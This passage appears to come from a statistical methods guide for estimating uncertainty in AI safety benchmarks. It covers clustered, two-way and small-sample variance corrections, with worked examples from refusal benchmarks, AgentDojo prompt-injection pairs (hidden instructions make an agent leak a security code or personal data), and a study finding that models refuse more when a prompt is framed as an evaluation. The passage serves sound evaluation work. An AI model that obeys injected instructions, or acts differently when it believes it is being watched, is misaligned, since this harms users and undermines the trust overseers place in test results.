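The prompt-clustered interval is calculated with the 18 models as fixed and the prompts as a sample, so it suits a researcher who has to pick one of these models and wants to know whether the gap would persist on other protein-design prompts. A claim about Anthropic's models in general, including ones outside the study, calls for the model-clustered interval, where the prompts are fixed and the models are the sample.

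*RefusalBench* calls the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question". That is right for the general claim, but the researcher choosing among the 18 models has no reason to use it. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Not What, But How*, which compares how three language models phrase their answers to the same Reddit posts. Their estimating equations allow for dependence between the three responses to a post, which is enough for conclusions about those three models.

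Even the wider interval may be too narrow for the general claim, because Anthropic's models are hardly independent draws. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials. *Cluster-Robust Inference* advises never clustering below the level at which a treatment varies, which here is the provider. But Anthropic would then be a single cluster, which isn't enough to estimate how much providers like it vary. The regression makes the residuals of Anthropic's responses sum to zero, so that cluster would add almost nothing to the estimated variance of the provider effect.

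The prompt-clustered interval has a smaller problem of the same kind. It treats the three prompts in each triple as independent, although they share a task. The regression adjusts for eight broad types of task, but this removes only part of what the prompts in a triple have in common. Clustering on the 47 triples would have been safer, because the triple is the highest level of grouping among the prompts.

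### What a correlation of 0.022 leaves out

*RefusalBench* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.022 within prompts and takes this as confirmation that clustered standard errors are enough, without a full multilevel model. The clustered sandwich variance is valid for any correlation within clusters, so a low correlation isn't needed to justify it. A correlation of 0.022 is also not negligible here. With 95 responses per prompt, the design effect for the overall refusal rate is $1+94\times0.022$, or 3.1, and with the 90 per prompt in the regression it is 3.0. The binomial standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.7.

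The correlation is also low partly because it pools models that behave very differently. As with the sycophancy data from eight Gemini models, differences between models add to the variance within each prompt. Many of the 19 models refuse almost nothing, so for them no prompt is much more likely than another to bring a refusal. DeepSeek R1 even tends to refuse different prompts from Anthropic's models. (The figure probably also leaves out the differences between risk tiers. Those alone would give two responses to the same prompt a correlation of 0.037.)

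For a single model, the dependence can be nearly total. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused 75% of the time. Two independent responses with that refusal rate would differ in 37.5% of trials, but these differed in only 0.9%. This implies a correlation of 0.98 between responses to the same prompt. Within the benign tier, the correlation is at least 0.94, even if all six disagreements occurred there.

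Grouping by prompt matters for the rates of individual models because *RefusalBench* computes Wilson intervals from the number of responses. For Opus 4.6 on benign prompts, it reports a refusal rate of 33.3% with an interval of 27.6% to 39.6%. If the five responses to each prompt always agree, the effective sample size is 47, the number of prompts, and the Wilson interval widens to about 22% to 48%.

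A single average correlation is a poor guide to the odds ratio too. For a regression coefficient, Cameron and colleagues give an approximate inflation factor for the variance,

$$1+\rho_x\,\rho_u\,(\bar m-1),$$

where $\rho_x$ is the correlation of the predictor within clusters, $\rho_u$ that of the residuals, and $\bar m$ the average cluster size. Every prompt went to the same four Anthropic models and the same 14 others, so within prompts $\rho_x$ is slightly negative and the formula predicts no inflation at all. Within models, the predictor never changes, so $\rho_x$ is 1 and the residual correlation counts in full, over about 705 responses per model.

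Yet clustering by prompt did increase the standard error. The prompt-clustered standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.19, whereas an unadjusted comparison that treats all responses as independent would give about 0.05. Adjusting for tier and task accounts for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the 20 Anthropic responses to each prompt, which tend to agree with one another much more than with the other 70. The inflation formula leaves this out because it assumes one correlation for all pairs, while the clustered sandwich includes it by using the product for each pair.

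### Tiers that share a triple

*RefusalBench* uses Youden's $J$ to measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. Here $J$ is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. To get an interval for $J$, the paper adds the variances of the two rates, on the grounds that the benign and dual-use "bundles are disjoint". The prompts are disjoint, but each bundle is a triple with one prompt from every tier, so the two rates can be correlated. The correct variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

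The direction of the error depends on the model. If a model refuses both versions of some tasks and neither version of others, the covariance is positive and the published method overstates the variance. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt every time, so its covariance is zero and the assumption causes no error.

GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the time on benign prompts and 87.7% on dual-use ones, so $J$ is 0.298. Suppose its five responses to a prompt always agree. With 47 independent triples, the standard error of $J$ is then 8.7 points if refusals in the two tiers are unrelated. It falls to 6.7 points if the model refuses the dual-use version of every task whose benign version it refuses, and rises to 9.8 if refusals in the two tiers overlap as little as possible. Counting the 235 responses in each tier as independent gives about 3.9 points, so treating repeated responses as independent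 changes the standard error more here than the assumption about tiers does.

The evaluator can solve both problems by averaging the five responses to each prompt, taking the difference between the dual-use and benign averages within each triple, and computing the ordinary standard error of the 47 differences. *RefusalBench* already calculates these differences for another purpose.

### Crossed groups

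Prompts and models in *RefusalBench* are crossed, since every prompt goes to every model and neither grouping is nested in the other. Tests of AI agents often have this crossed structure within the items themselves. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A user task might be to summarise a day's appointments, and an injection task to send a security code to the attacker.

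The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same simulated environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 pairs.

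Debenedetti and colleagues report an attack success rate of 47.7% for GPT-4o, plus or minus 3.9 points, which is the binomial interval for 629 independent trials. Trials that share an injection task are unlikely to be independent. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, while one travel task that required the agent to book an expensive hotel and leak personal data never succeeded.

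The interval for performance without attacks is easier to correct. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of user tasks, and the reported margin of 3.6 points again corresponds to 629 trials. But there are only 97 user tasks without an attack, and the figures fit a calculation that counts each task once for every injection task in its environment. With 97 tasks, the margin should be about 9 points.

### The two-way formula

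With crossed groups, two items can be dependent if they share a user task, an injection task or both. The variance estimate should therefore include the product of residuals for every such pair. Clustering by user task, grouping A, collects the pairs that share a user task. Clustering by injection task, grouping B, collects those that share an injection task. Adding the two variances counts twice every pair that shares both, including each item paired with itself. Clustering on the combination of both tasks gives exactly these duplicates, and subtracting them leaves

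$$V=V_A+V_B-V_{AB}.$$

Cameron and colleagues derived this formula for regressions and other M-estimators. An evaluator can compute it by running ordinary software for clustered standard errors three times. If each pair is run only once, $V_{AB}$ is the binomial variance. With three crossed groupings, the same counting argument gives seven terms.

A small grid shows what one-way clustering misses. Five user tasks meet five injection tasks, and 1 marks a successful attack:

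| | Injection 1 | Injection 2 | Injection 3 | Injection 4 | Injection 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| User task 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| User task 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| User task 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| User task 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The success rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%, so an average row has three successes. The row totals deviate from this by 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and their squares sum to 10. The columns give the same sum. The binomial part is $25\times0.6\times0.4=6$. The three variances, each divided by $25^2$, are:

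| Method | Sum of products | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 6 | 9.8 points |
| Clustered by user task only | 10 | 12.6 points |
| Clustered by injection task only | 10 | 12.6 points |
| Two-way | 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 | 15.0 points |

Dependence between items adds 8 to the binomial sum, but clustering by row or by column alone includes only 4 of that. Each item shares a row with four others and a column with four others, and one-way clustering leaves out the covariances with one of these sets.

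In practice, the two groupings rarely affect the standard error equally. In *AgentDojo*, an injection task appears in 23 pairs on average and a user task in six or seven. Suppose, for illustration, that pairs with the same injection task have a correlation of 0.2 and pairs with the same user task 0.1. The standard error for GPT-4o's attack success rate is then 2.5 points when clustering by user task, 4.9 by injection task and 5.2 by both, compared with the binomial 2.0. Adding user tasks would hardly reduce it, because there are too few injection tasks.

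The formula also gives an interval for *RefusalBench* that allows for both new prompts and new models. The two squared standard errors of the log odds ratio sum to 0.48. The term to subtract, from clustering on each combination of prompt and model, is unpublished but must be small. Without subtracting it, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 5.4 to 81.6. This is barely wider than the interval clustered by model alone, because adding a second grouping has little effect when the first accounts for most of the variance.

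The two-way variance can be negative because it subtracts a term. If the 15 successes in the grid were spread so that every row and column had exactly three, both one-way sums would be zero and the two-way sum would be −6. Cameron and colleagues found that negative variances were infrequent and occurred mostly in data with very few clusters and no real need for a second grouping. When the variance is negative, they suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. Both are zero in the evenly spread grid, so the comparison should also include the binomial standard error.

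Two-way clustering needs many clusters in both groupings, and the grouping with fewer clusters limits its reliability. The number of injection tasks (27) therefore matters more than the number of pairs (629). A common error is to cluster only on the combination of user task and injection task, which treats two pairs with the same injection task as independent. With one run per pair, this is the same as not clustering, because each cluster contains a single observation.

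Two-way clustering is unnecessary if the second grouping is a short list of named models. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares how a base model and its instruction-tuned version react when a prompt is presented as an evaluation. It pools 1,680 trials and clusters them by item, putting both models' responses to each of the 20 items in the same cluster. The conclusion is about these two models, so only the items need to be treated as a sample.

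### Prompts that merely resemble one another

Many benchmarks have no template labels. Their prompts come from several authors or from a language model. Some prompts are near-copies, some share a trick, and others share only a topic. An evaluator can build clusters by turning each prompt into a vector with a language model and linking every pair whose similarity is above a threshold. This tends to form chains, where prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, so all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common. At a slightly lower threshold, a single cluster may contain most of the benchmark, and the clustered sandwich variance estimator then fails.

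Weighting pairs by distance avoids the chains. The economist Timothy Conley introduced such variances in 1999 for data from places on a map, where nearby observations are more alike. For a safety rate with labels $s_i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,(s_i-\hat p)(s_j-\hat p),$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for an item paired with itself and falls to 0 as the two prompts become less similar. The clustered sandwich is the special case in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 within clusters and 0 between them. A and C can now have a weight of zero even though both have a positive weight with B.

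The weights still need a cut-off, and prompts rarely provide a natural one. Take the earlier benchmark of 300 harmful prompts with a compliance rate of 12%, and suppose that each prompt has 3 very close neighbours with a correlation of 0.5, 10 fairly close ones with 0.15, and 40 distant ones with 0.03. With a weight of 1 for every pair inside the cut-off, the expected results are approximately:

| Pairs included | Design effect | Standard error |
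|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.9 points |
| Very close | 2.5 | 3.0 points |
| Also fairly close | 4.0 | 3.8 points |
| Also distant | 5.2 | 4.3 points |

Each of the 40 distant neighbours has a correlation too small to notice, but together they add almost as much variance as the three near-copies. A stricter cut-off excludes them, while a looser one adds more noise. As the cut-off loosens further, the estimate eventually shrinks again, reaching zero when every pair has a weight of 1, which is equivalent to putting every item in a single cluster. A sharp cut-off can also produce a negative variance estimate. Weights that form a positive semidefinite matrix, such as cosine similarities between the vectors or their squares, prevent this.

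Similar wording is also only a proxy for whether the model tends to fail on the prompts together. Two requests about unrelated crimes may both succeed because they use the same role-play trick, but a topic-based similarity measure would put them far apart. Conley's method assumes that dependence fades with distance, so it can't correct a distance measure that ignores the trick. If the prompt writers labeled the trick each prompt uses, that would probably help more than a better similarity measure.

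Without such labels, an evaluator can choose the similarity measure and a main cut-off before seeing the results, then report the standard error at that cut-off and two or three others. If the standard error stays roughly constant over a wide range of cut-offs, the choice of cut-off hardly matters. If it keeps rising as the cut-off loosens, the reported standard error is better read as a lower limit.

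## When there are few clusters

With few clusters, the clustered sandwich estimator underestimates the variance on average, and its estimates vary a lot from one benchmark to the next. A nominal 95% interval then misses the true rate more than 5% of the time.

### Why the interval is too short

Take $C$ clusters of equal size, with observed rates $p_c$ that vary around the true rate $p$ with variance $v$. The variance of $\hat p$ is then $v/C$. The sandwich measures each cluster's deviation from $\hat p$, because $p$ is unknown. But $\hat p$ is the average of these same cluster rates, so they lie closer to it than to $p$:

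$$\sum_c(p_c-\hat p)^2=\sum_c(p_c-p)^2-C(\hat p-p)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is $Cv$ and the second is $v$, which leaves $(C-1)v$. Dividing by $C^2$ gives the expected variance estimate, which is $(C-1)/C$ times the true variance. With five clusters, the estimate is 20% too small on average.

The noise in the variance estimate lowers coverage more than its bias does. If the cluster rates are roughly normal, the coverage of $\hat p\pm1.96$ standard errors is the probability that a $t$ variable with $C-1$ degrees of freedom lies within $1.96\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$ of zero. For five clusters, this limit is 1.75 and the coverage is about 85%. Removing the bias but keeping 1.96 raises the coverage only to 88%.

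| Clusters | Average variance estimate, as share of the truth | Coverage with 1.96 | Critical value of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 12.71 |
| 5 | 80% | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 95% | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 98% | 94% | 2.01 |

The simplest remedy is to multiply the variance by $C/(C-1)$ and replace 1.96 with the critical value in the last column. This is exact when the clusters are the same size and their rates are normally distributed, because it gives the ordinary $t$ interval for the mean of the cluster rates. With five clusters, the interval becomes 58% wider.

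For the 20-template data, the interval widens from 1.3–22.7% to 0.3–23.7%. Even the wider interval relies on an assumption of normality, and these data are far from normal. Thirteen of the 20 templates had no failures, and two had eight each.

### Corrections that depend on cluster size

Each cluster pulls the overall rate towards its own, which makes its residuals too small, especially if the cluster is large. The factor $C/(C-1)$ does not account for differences in cluster size. In 2002, Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed a bias-reduced estimator, now usually called CR2, that adjusts each cluster separately. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, extended it to a wider class of regressions.

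CR2 requires a working model of the errors, usually that they are independent with equal variance, and is exactly unbiased if that model is right. In a regression, the adjustment multiplies each cluster's residuals by a matrix. For a plain rate it reduces to a division. With $U_c$ for the sum of the residuals in cluster $c$ and $w_c=m_c/n$ for the cluster's share of the items, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\frac{U_c^2}{1-w_c}.$$

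Bell and McCaffrey also replaced $C-1$ with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which are twice the squared mean of the variance estimate divided by its variance. The noisier the estimate, the fewer the degrees of freedom. For a rate under the independent working model, they are

$$\nu=\Big[\sum_cw_c^2+\sum_{c\neq d}\frac{w_c^2\,w_d^2}{(1-w_c)(1-w_d)}\Big]^{-1}.$$

When the clusters are the same size, the degrees of freedom $\nu$ equal $C-1$, so ten equal templates give $\nu = 9$ and a 95% critical value of 2.26. If one of the ten supplies 55% of the prompts and the others 5% each, $\nu$ falls to 2.8 and the critical value rises to 3.3.

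The cluster jackknife, or CR3, leaves out one cluster at a time and recalculates the rate. With $\hat p_{(-c)}$ for the rate without cluster $c$, its variance is

$$\frac{C-1}{C}\sum_c\big(\hat p_{(-c)}-\hat p\big)^2.$$

For a rate, apart from the factor in front, CR3 differs from CR2 only in dividing each $U_c^2$ by $(1-w_c)^2$ instead of $1-w_c$. When clusters are the same size, the simple factor, CR2 and CR3 all give the same variance.

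The standard errors can differ greatly when clusters are unequal. For the earlier benchmark with templates of 80, 10 and 10 prompts and an overall rate of 15%, the standard error is 9.8 points uncorrected, 12.0 with the simple factor, 18.9 with CR2 and 33.1 with the jackknife. The jackknife figure is so large because the rate without the 80-prompt template is 55%. The Satterthwaite degrees of freedom are 1.2, far too few for a useful interval. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends reporting the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, which would show that this result depends on one template.

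None of the corrections is reliably cautious. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive the exact bias and give an example with ten treated clusters, nine of 20 observations and one of 200, alongside ten untreated ones. Even with the simple factor, the estimated contribution of the treated clusters to the variance ranges from 12% too large to 72% too small, depending on which clusters have correlated errors. Applying the three formulas to a plain rate over just those ten clusters gives these biases:

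| Where observations have a correlation of 0.3 | Simple factor | CR2 | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every cluster | −63% | −40% | +3% |
| Only in the large cluster | −71% | −48% | −6% |
| Only in the nine small clusters | +18% | +41% | +88% |

The jackknife estimate is nearly right in the first two cases, and the first is the most plausible for a benchmark. In the third, it is almost twice the true variance. The CR2 estimate is far too small in the first two cases because its working model assumes no correlation.

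### The wild cluster bootstrap

Another approach is to keep the usual clustered standard error and simulate the critical value. To test whether the true rate could be $p_0$, the evaluator computes a $t$ statistic, the distance between $\hat p$ and $p_0$ in standard errors, and then:

1. subtracts $p_0$ from every label;
2. draws +1 or −1 at random for each cluster, multiplies all the differences in the cluster by it, and adds $p_0$ back;
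3. computes the rate and the $t$ statistic for the artificial data;
4. repeats the second and third steps many times.

The p-value is the share of artificial $t$ statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one. The confidence interval contains every $p_0$ with a p-value above 5%. All the labels in a cluster change sign together, so the artificial data keep the correlation within clusters. Economists call this method the restricted wild cluster bootstrap because it imposes $p_0$ when it generates the data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends using it routinely for regressions, at least as a check on the other methods.

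For the 20-template data, the p-value for a true rate of 5% is 0.29, and the interval runs from about 1.4% to 24%. Its lower limit is higher than the $t$ interval's 0.3% because the method doesn't force the interval to be symmetric. But the method does assume that a cluster is as likely to be a given distance above the true rate as below it, which is doubtful when most templates have no failures.

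With very few clusters, there are few possible combinations of random signs. Five clusters have 32 sign patterns, but reversing every sign gives the same absolute $t$ statistic, so only 16 are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above 5%, so the 95% interval can't exclude any rate. Pesaran and Xie cite work by Matthew Webb showing that weights with six possible values instead of two improve the method with 12 or fewer clusters.

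Unequal clusters also make the standard version of this bootstrap less reliable. In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb explain that the usual clustered standard error may fail when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest, or when only a few clusters receive the treatment. They propose several new variants of the bootstrap and a fast way to compute the jackknife.

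### How the corrections perform in simulations

Most simulations measure how often a test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis. A rejection rate of 12% means that the nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value 88% of the time.

Pustejovsky and Tipton reviewed four earlier studies with nearly 100 combinations of settings and 5 to 50 clusters. Tests using the simple factor with $C-1$ degrees of freedom rejected true null hypotheses between 1% and 34% of the time. Tests using CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom rejected them at most 6% of the time, except in a setting where only three of 30 clusters received the treatment and the rate reached 13%. They attribute that exception to too few degrees of freedom, since the Satterthwaite approximation can fail when the degrees of freedom fall below about four or five.

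They then simulated 648 conditions of their own. For tests of a single effect, the standard method rejected up to 12.4% of the time with 15 clusters and still up to 7.2% with 50. Across all tests, including joint tests of several effects, CR2's rejection rate never exceeded 7.3% with 15 clusters and stayed between 3.2% and 5.7% with 30 or more. They warn against using the number of clusters alone to judge whether a correction is necessary, because imbalance between clusters also matters.

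Pesaran and Xie compared the methods, including a bootstrap variant by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, on data with 50 equal clusters. When the treatment was constant within clusters and errors were independent, the test with 49 degrees of freedom rejected 6.9% of the time with the simple factor, 6.4% with CR2 and 5.8% with the jackknife. The bootstrap test rejected 5.5% of the time. *Cluster-Robust Inference* similarly concludes from earlier simulations that, of the three variance estimators, the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests, though it sometimes rejects too rarely.

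These results come from regressions, mostly with continuous outcomes. For a plain rate with equal clusters, the simple factor is as good as CR2 or the jackknife and much easier to explain. With unequal clusters, the jackknife seems the safer default, because for a safety claim, underestimating the standard error is usually worse than overestimating it.

A comparison needs enough clusters in each group. If a developer tests a new system prompt on three templates and the old one on 97, the three templates limit the precision of the difference, and testing the old prompt on more templates hardly helps.

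### Borrowing the variance from a pilot

No correction can supply information about clusters that the benchmark doesn't contain. In November 2026, Qiu tested whether a pilot or earlier results could provide that information. Qiu calls the clusters "sources", which are templates in GSM-Symbolic and repositories in SWE-bench Verified.

For GSM-Symbolic, a small maths model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, which derive from 100 original questions. Qiu estimated the variances from 15 of the original questions and checked the predictions on the other 85, repeating this for 20 random splits. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of 129 public submissions on the same 500 tasks, with 10 submissions as the pilot and the other 119 as the test.

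Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole sources from the evaluated sample, which has the same weakness as the clustered sandwich. The coverage of its nominal 95% intervals fell with the number of sources:

| Benchmark | Sources × problems per source | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 91% |
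| SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 40 | 0% |

For eight, four and two repositories, the normal formula predicts coverage of 89%, 81% and 60%, fairly close to the observed values. For ten templates it predicts 90%, but the samples took four, three and three templates from three difficulty levels. A stratified estimate measures deviations within each level, so it underestimates the variance by a quarter in the level with four templates and by a third in the levels with three. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 85%, the observed value.

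Qiu instead multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect, using the pilot's estimate of the intraclass correlation. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. With ten templates, it raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual standard deviation of 9.2.

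The pilot needs enough sources. With 15 questions, the median estimate of $\rho$ on GSM-Symbolic was 0.74, and 90% of the estimates lay between 0.66 and 0.85. (The rough value of 0.5 given earlier assumed a pool of only 100 templates.) The predicted increase in the standard deviation was usually between 11% below and 16% above the measured increase. With six questions, the range was 38% below to 20% above, and the median $\rho$ was only 0.67, so small pilots tended to understate the dependence. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several problems from each.

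On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions gave almost as good a prediction as ten, because every submission covers all the repositories. But $\rho$ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across submissions, so the prediction fits a typical system better than any particular one. A safety team could use item-level results from earlier models in the same way, with the same limitation. If a new model has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, the old $\rho$ may be much too low.

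The correction also failed when Qiu scored a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded: with ten templates, coverage was only 76%. An attack success rate has the same form when the attacker gets 16 attempts per prompt, so evaluators should test the correction before using it for such rates.

A new pilot can require more model responses than the evaluation itself. Qiu's pilot needed 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems. A pilot that large is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse its estimate or its results already exist.

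### One cluster, or one per stratum

If every prompt comes from one template, the clustered sandwich gives a variance of zero, and a different formula would not help. A failure rate of 20% on that template is equally compatible with a rate of 20% on every template and with rates that range from 0% to 100%. The data contain no comparison between templates, so the variance between them would be unidentified even with unlimited prompts from that one template.

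The same problem arises when a benchmark has one cluster in each stratum. Suppose a developer writes one scenario with 50 prompts for each of ten policy categories. Each scenario's rate is its category's average plus the scenario's own deviation from that average, but we observe only the sum. If the benchmark covers every category, the standard error should reflect only the deviations, but we can't separate them from the differences between categories using these data.

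Suppose a benchmark has ten categories, each with one scenario of 50 prompts. Treating the scenarios as ten clusters from one population tends to give too large a standard error, because it includes differences between categories as well as differences between scenarios within a category. This is a reasonable fallback if the developer discloses it. Treating each category separately gives a standard error of zero, and treating the 500 prompts as independent usually gives one that is too small. Writing a second scenario for each category would solve the problem, even if each scenario then had only 25 prompts.

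### A framing study with 20 items

With few clusters, a conclusion can also depend on the choice of test. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, the 20-item study described earlier, uses two wordings of each item and three framings (a safety evaluation, live use or no context). It samples seven responses to each combination, or 840 per model.

The researchers had registered a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item as their main analysis. For the headline results they instead used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because they judged 20 clusters barely enough for the sandwich. This test takes one difference per item, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Their reason for switching is sound, but they also cite the small number of items as a reason to prefer the sandwich over a multilevel model. They plan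 to return to the regression in a full study with 480 items.

The p-values below are for the instruction-tuned OLMo-3 model and for its comparison with the base model:

| Effect | Clustered regression | Wilcoxon | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, evaluation vs no context | 0.001 | 0.007 | |
| Harmful answers, evaluation vs live use | 0.175 | 0.024 | |
| Refusals, difference between the models in the effect of evaluation framing | 0.050 | | 0.062 |
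| Harmful answers, the same difference | 0.025 | | 0.18 |

The first result holds under both tests. Refusals rose by 11.8 points when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, with increases on 12 of the 20 items.

The evidence on harmful answers is much weaker. Evaluation framing lowered their rate by 3.6 points compared with live use, but 14 items showed no difference. The Wilcoxon result depends on the other six, which all changed in the same direction. The exact two-sided p-value for six such differences is 2/64, or 0.031, slightly above the published 0.024. One item produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful answers. That item can dominate the regression but contributes only one rank to the Wilcoxon test. This probably explains much of the difference between the regression's p-value of 0.175 and the Wilcoxon test's 0.024.

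The regression used the normal distribution to test the difference between the models. A $t$ distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise the p-value of 0.050 to about 0.065, close to the bootstrap value, and the p-value of 0.025 to about 0.037. The remaining gap between 0.037 and the bootstrap value of 0.18 comes from resamples with hardly any harmful answers, whose standard errors are unstable. The researchers therefore kept 0.025 as their main figure for harmful answers and noted that 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. However, 0.025 comes from the approximation that they had considered too fragile for their headline results.

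For studies with few clusters, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of conventional clustered standard errors. It also recommends reporting the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. The framing study reports results from several methods, so readers can see that its refusal result is fairly robust but its result on harmful answers is not.

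## When failures are rare or absent

The corrections for small numbers of clusters all rescale the observed variation between clusters. If a model passes every test, as developers hope, there is no variation to rescale, so the sandwich variance can't be used to measure the uncertainty in the result, however many templates the benchmark has.

### Why the standard error is zero

With no failures, every label is 0, so the estimated rate and all the residuals are 0. The clustered and unclustered sandwich standard errors are therefore both zero, and they stay zero under the factor $C/(C-1)$ or CR2, which only rescale zeros. The jackknife standard error is also zero, because the estimated rate is 0 whichever template is left out. The usual interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) notes for the plain binomial case.

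Resampling doesn't help when the data contain no failures, because every resample will also contain none. Dinu and Zeba (2026) bootstrap whole test cases in *Cortex*, a study of a control layer for coding agents. They warn that identical results in every cluster produce an interval of zero width, which is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty".

The wild cluster bootstrap also breaks down when no failures are observed. For any candidate rate $p_0$ above zero, the $t$ statistic from the real data is $p_0$ divided by a standard error of zero, so it is infinite. An artificial data set gives an infinite $t$ only if every cluster draws the same sign. With 20 clusters, this has a probability of about two in a million, so the test rejects every rate except zero.

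### A few failures in one template

Suppose all $k$ failures fall in one of $C$ equal templates. The squared cluster totals then add up to $k^2(C-1)/C$. After the usual factor $C/(C-1)$, the standard error is exactly $k/n$, the estimated rate, for any $C$ and $k$. The interval therefore runs from about $-1$ to $3$ times the estimate.

The upper limit of the sandwich interval can be far too low. With one failure in 520 prompts, the rate is 0.19% and the upper limit is 0.57%. The exact binomial interval, which assumes independent prompts, has an upper limit of 1.07%. The sandwich limit is only about half that, even though accounting for clustering should have made the interval wider.

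The result also depends heavily on whether the benchmark happens to include a bad template. Suppose a model fails on 40% of the prompts from one template in fifty and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 0.8%. A benchmark with 52 templates of ten prompts each has a 35% chance of including no bad template, and the evaluator would then report a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. This is the main reason a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 63% of the time, even though 52 clusters would normally be plenty.

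Comparisons based on a handful of failures are just as fragile. In Dinu and Zeba's pilot, 2 of 59 attacks succeeded against a coding agent labelled as Claude, and 1 of 60 succeeded when their control layer supervised it. The relative reduction is 51%, but the counts differ by only one attack, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.62. Dinu and Zeba call the comparison descriptive and report Wilson intervals of 0.9–11.5% and 0.3–8.9%. A bootstrap of the 60 cases would give roughly 0–5% for the second rate, because resampling can only repeat the one observed failure.

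### What a clean result rules out

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval doesn't need a standard error. It asks which true rates would make the observed count implausible. If the $n$ prompts are independent and the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation 3/n works because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand proposed it in 1983 as the "rule of three". For no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 with one failure and to 6.3 with two.

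A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit than a one-sided 95% bound because it allows only 2.5% for error at each end. For 520 prompts with no failures, its upper limit is 0.71%. The Wilson interval's upper limit reduces to $z^2/(n+z^2)$ when there are no failures, which gives 0.73%. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this formula resembles the rule of three. The two-sided limit is about a quarter higher than the one-sided limit, so a report that gives only "95%" is ambiguous.

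A bound of 0.57% is useful for common failures but gives little information about rare ones. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a model has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that reducing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 independent prompts.

### Putting an effective sample size into the exact bound

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274. Using 274 instead of 520 in the formula raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

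Survey statisticians have a standard method based on this substitution. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed it for surveys that sample people in clusters. In limited simulations, its coverage was better than that of intervals based on the normal, logit or Poisson approximation. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, sets out the steps:

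1. Divide $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by the clustered variance to get the effective sample size.
2. Multiply it by the squared ratio of two critical values of $t$, one with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and one with the degrees of freedom of the clustered design.
3. Multiply the result by $\hat p$ to get an effective number of failures.
4. Put both numbers, which are usually fractions, into the exact binomial formula.

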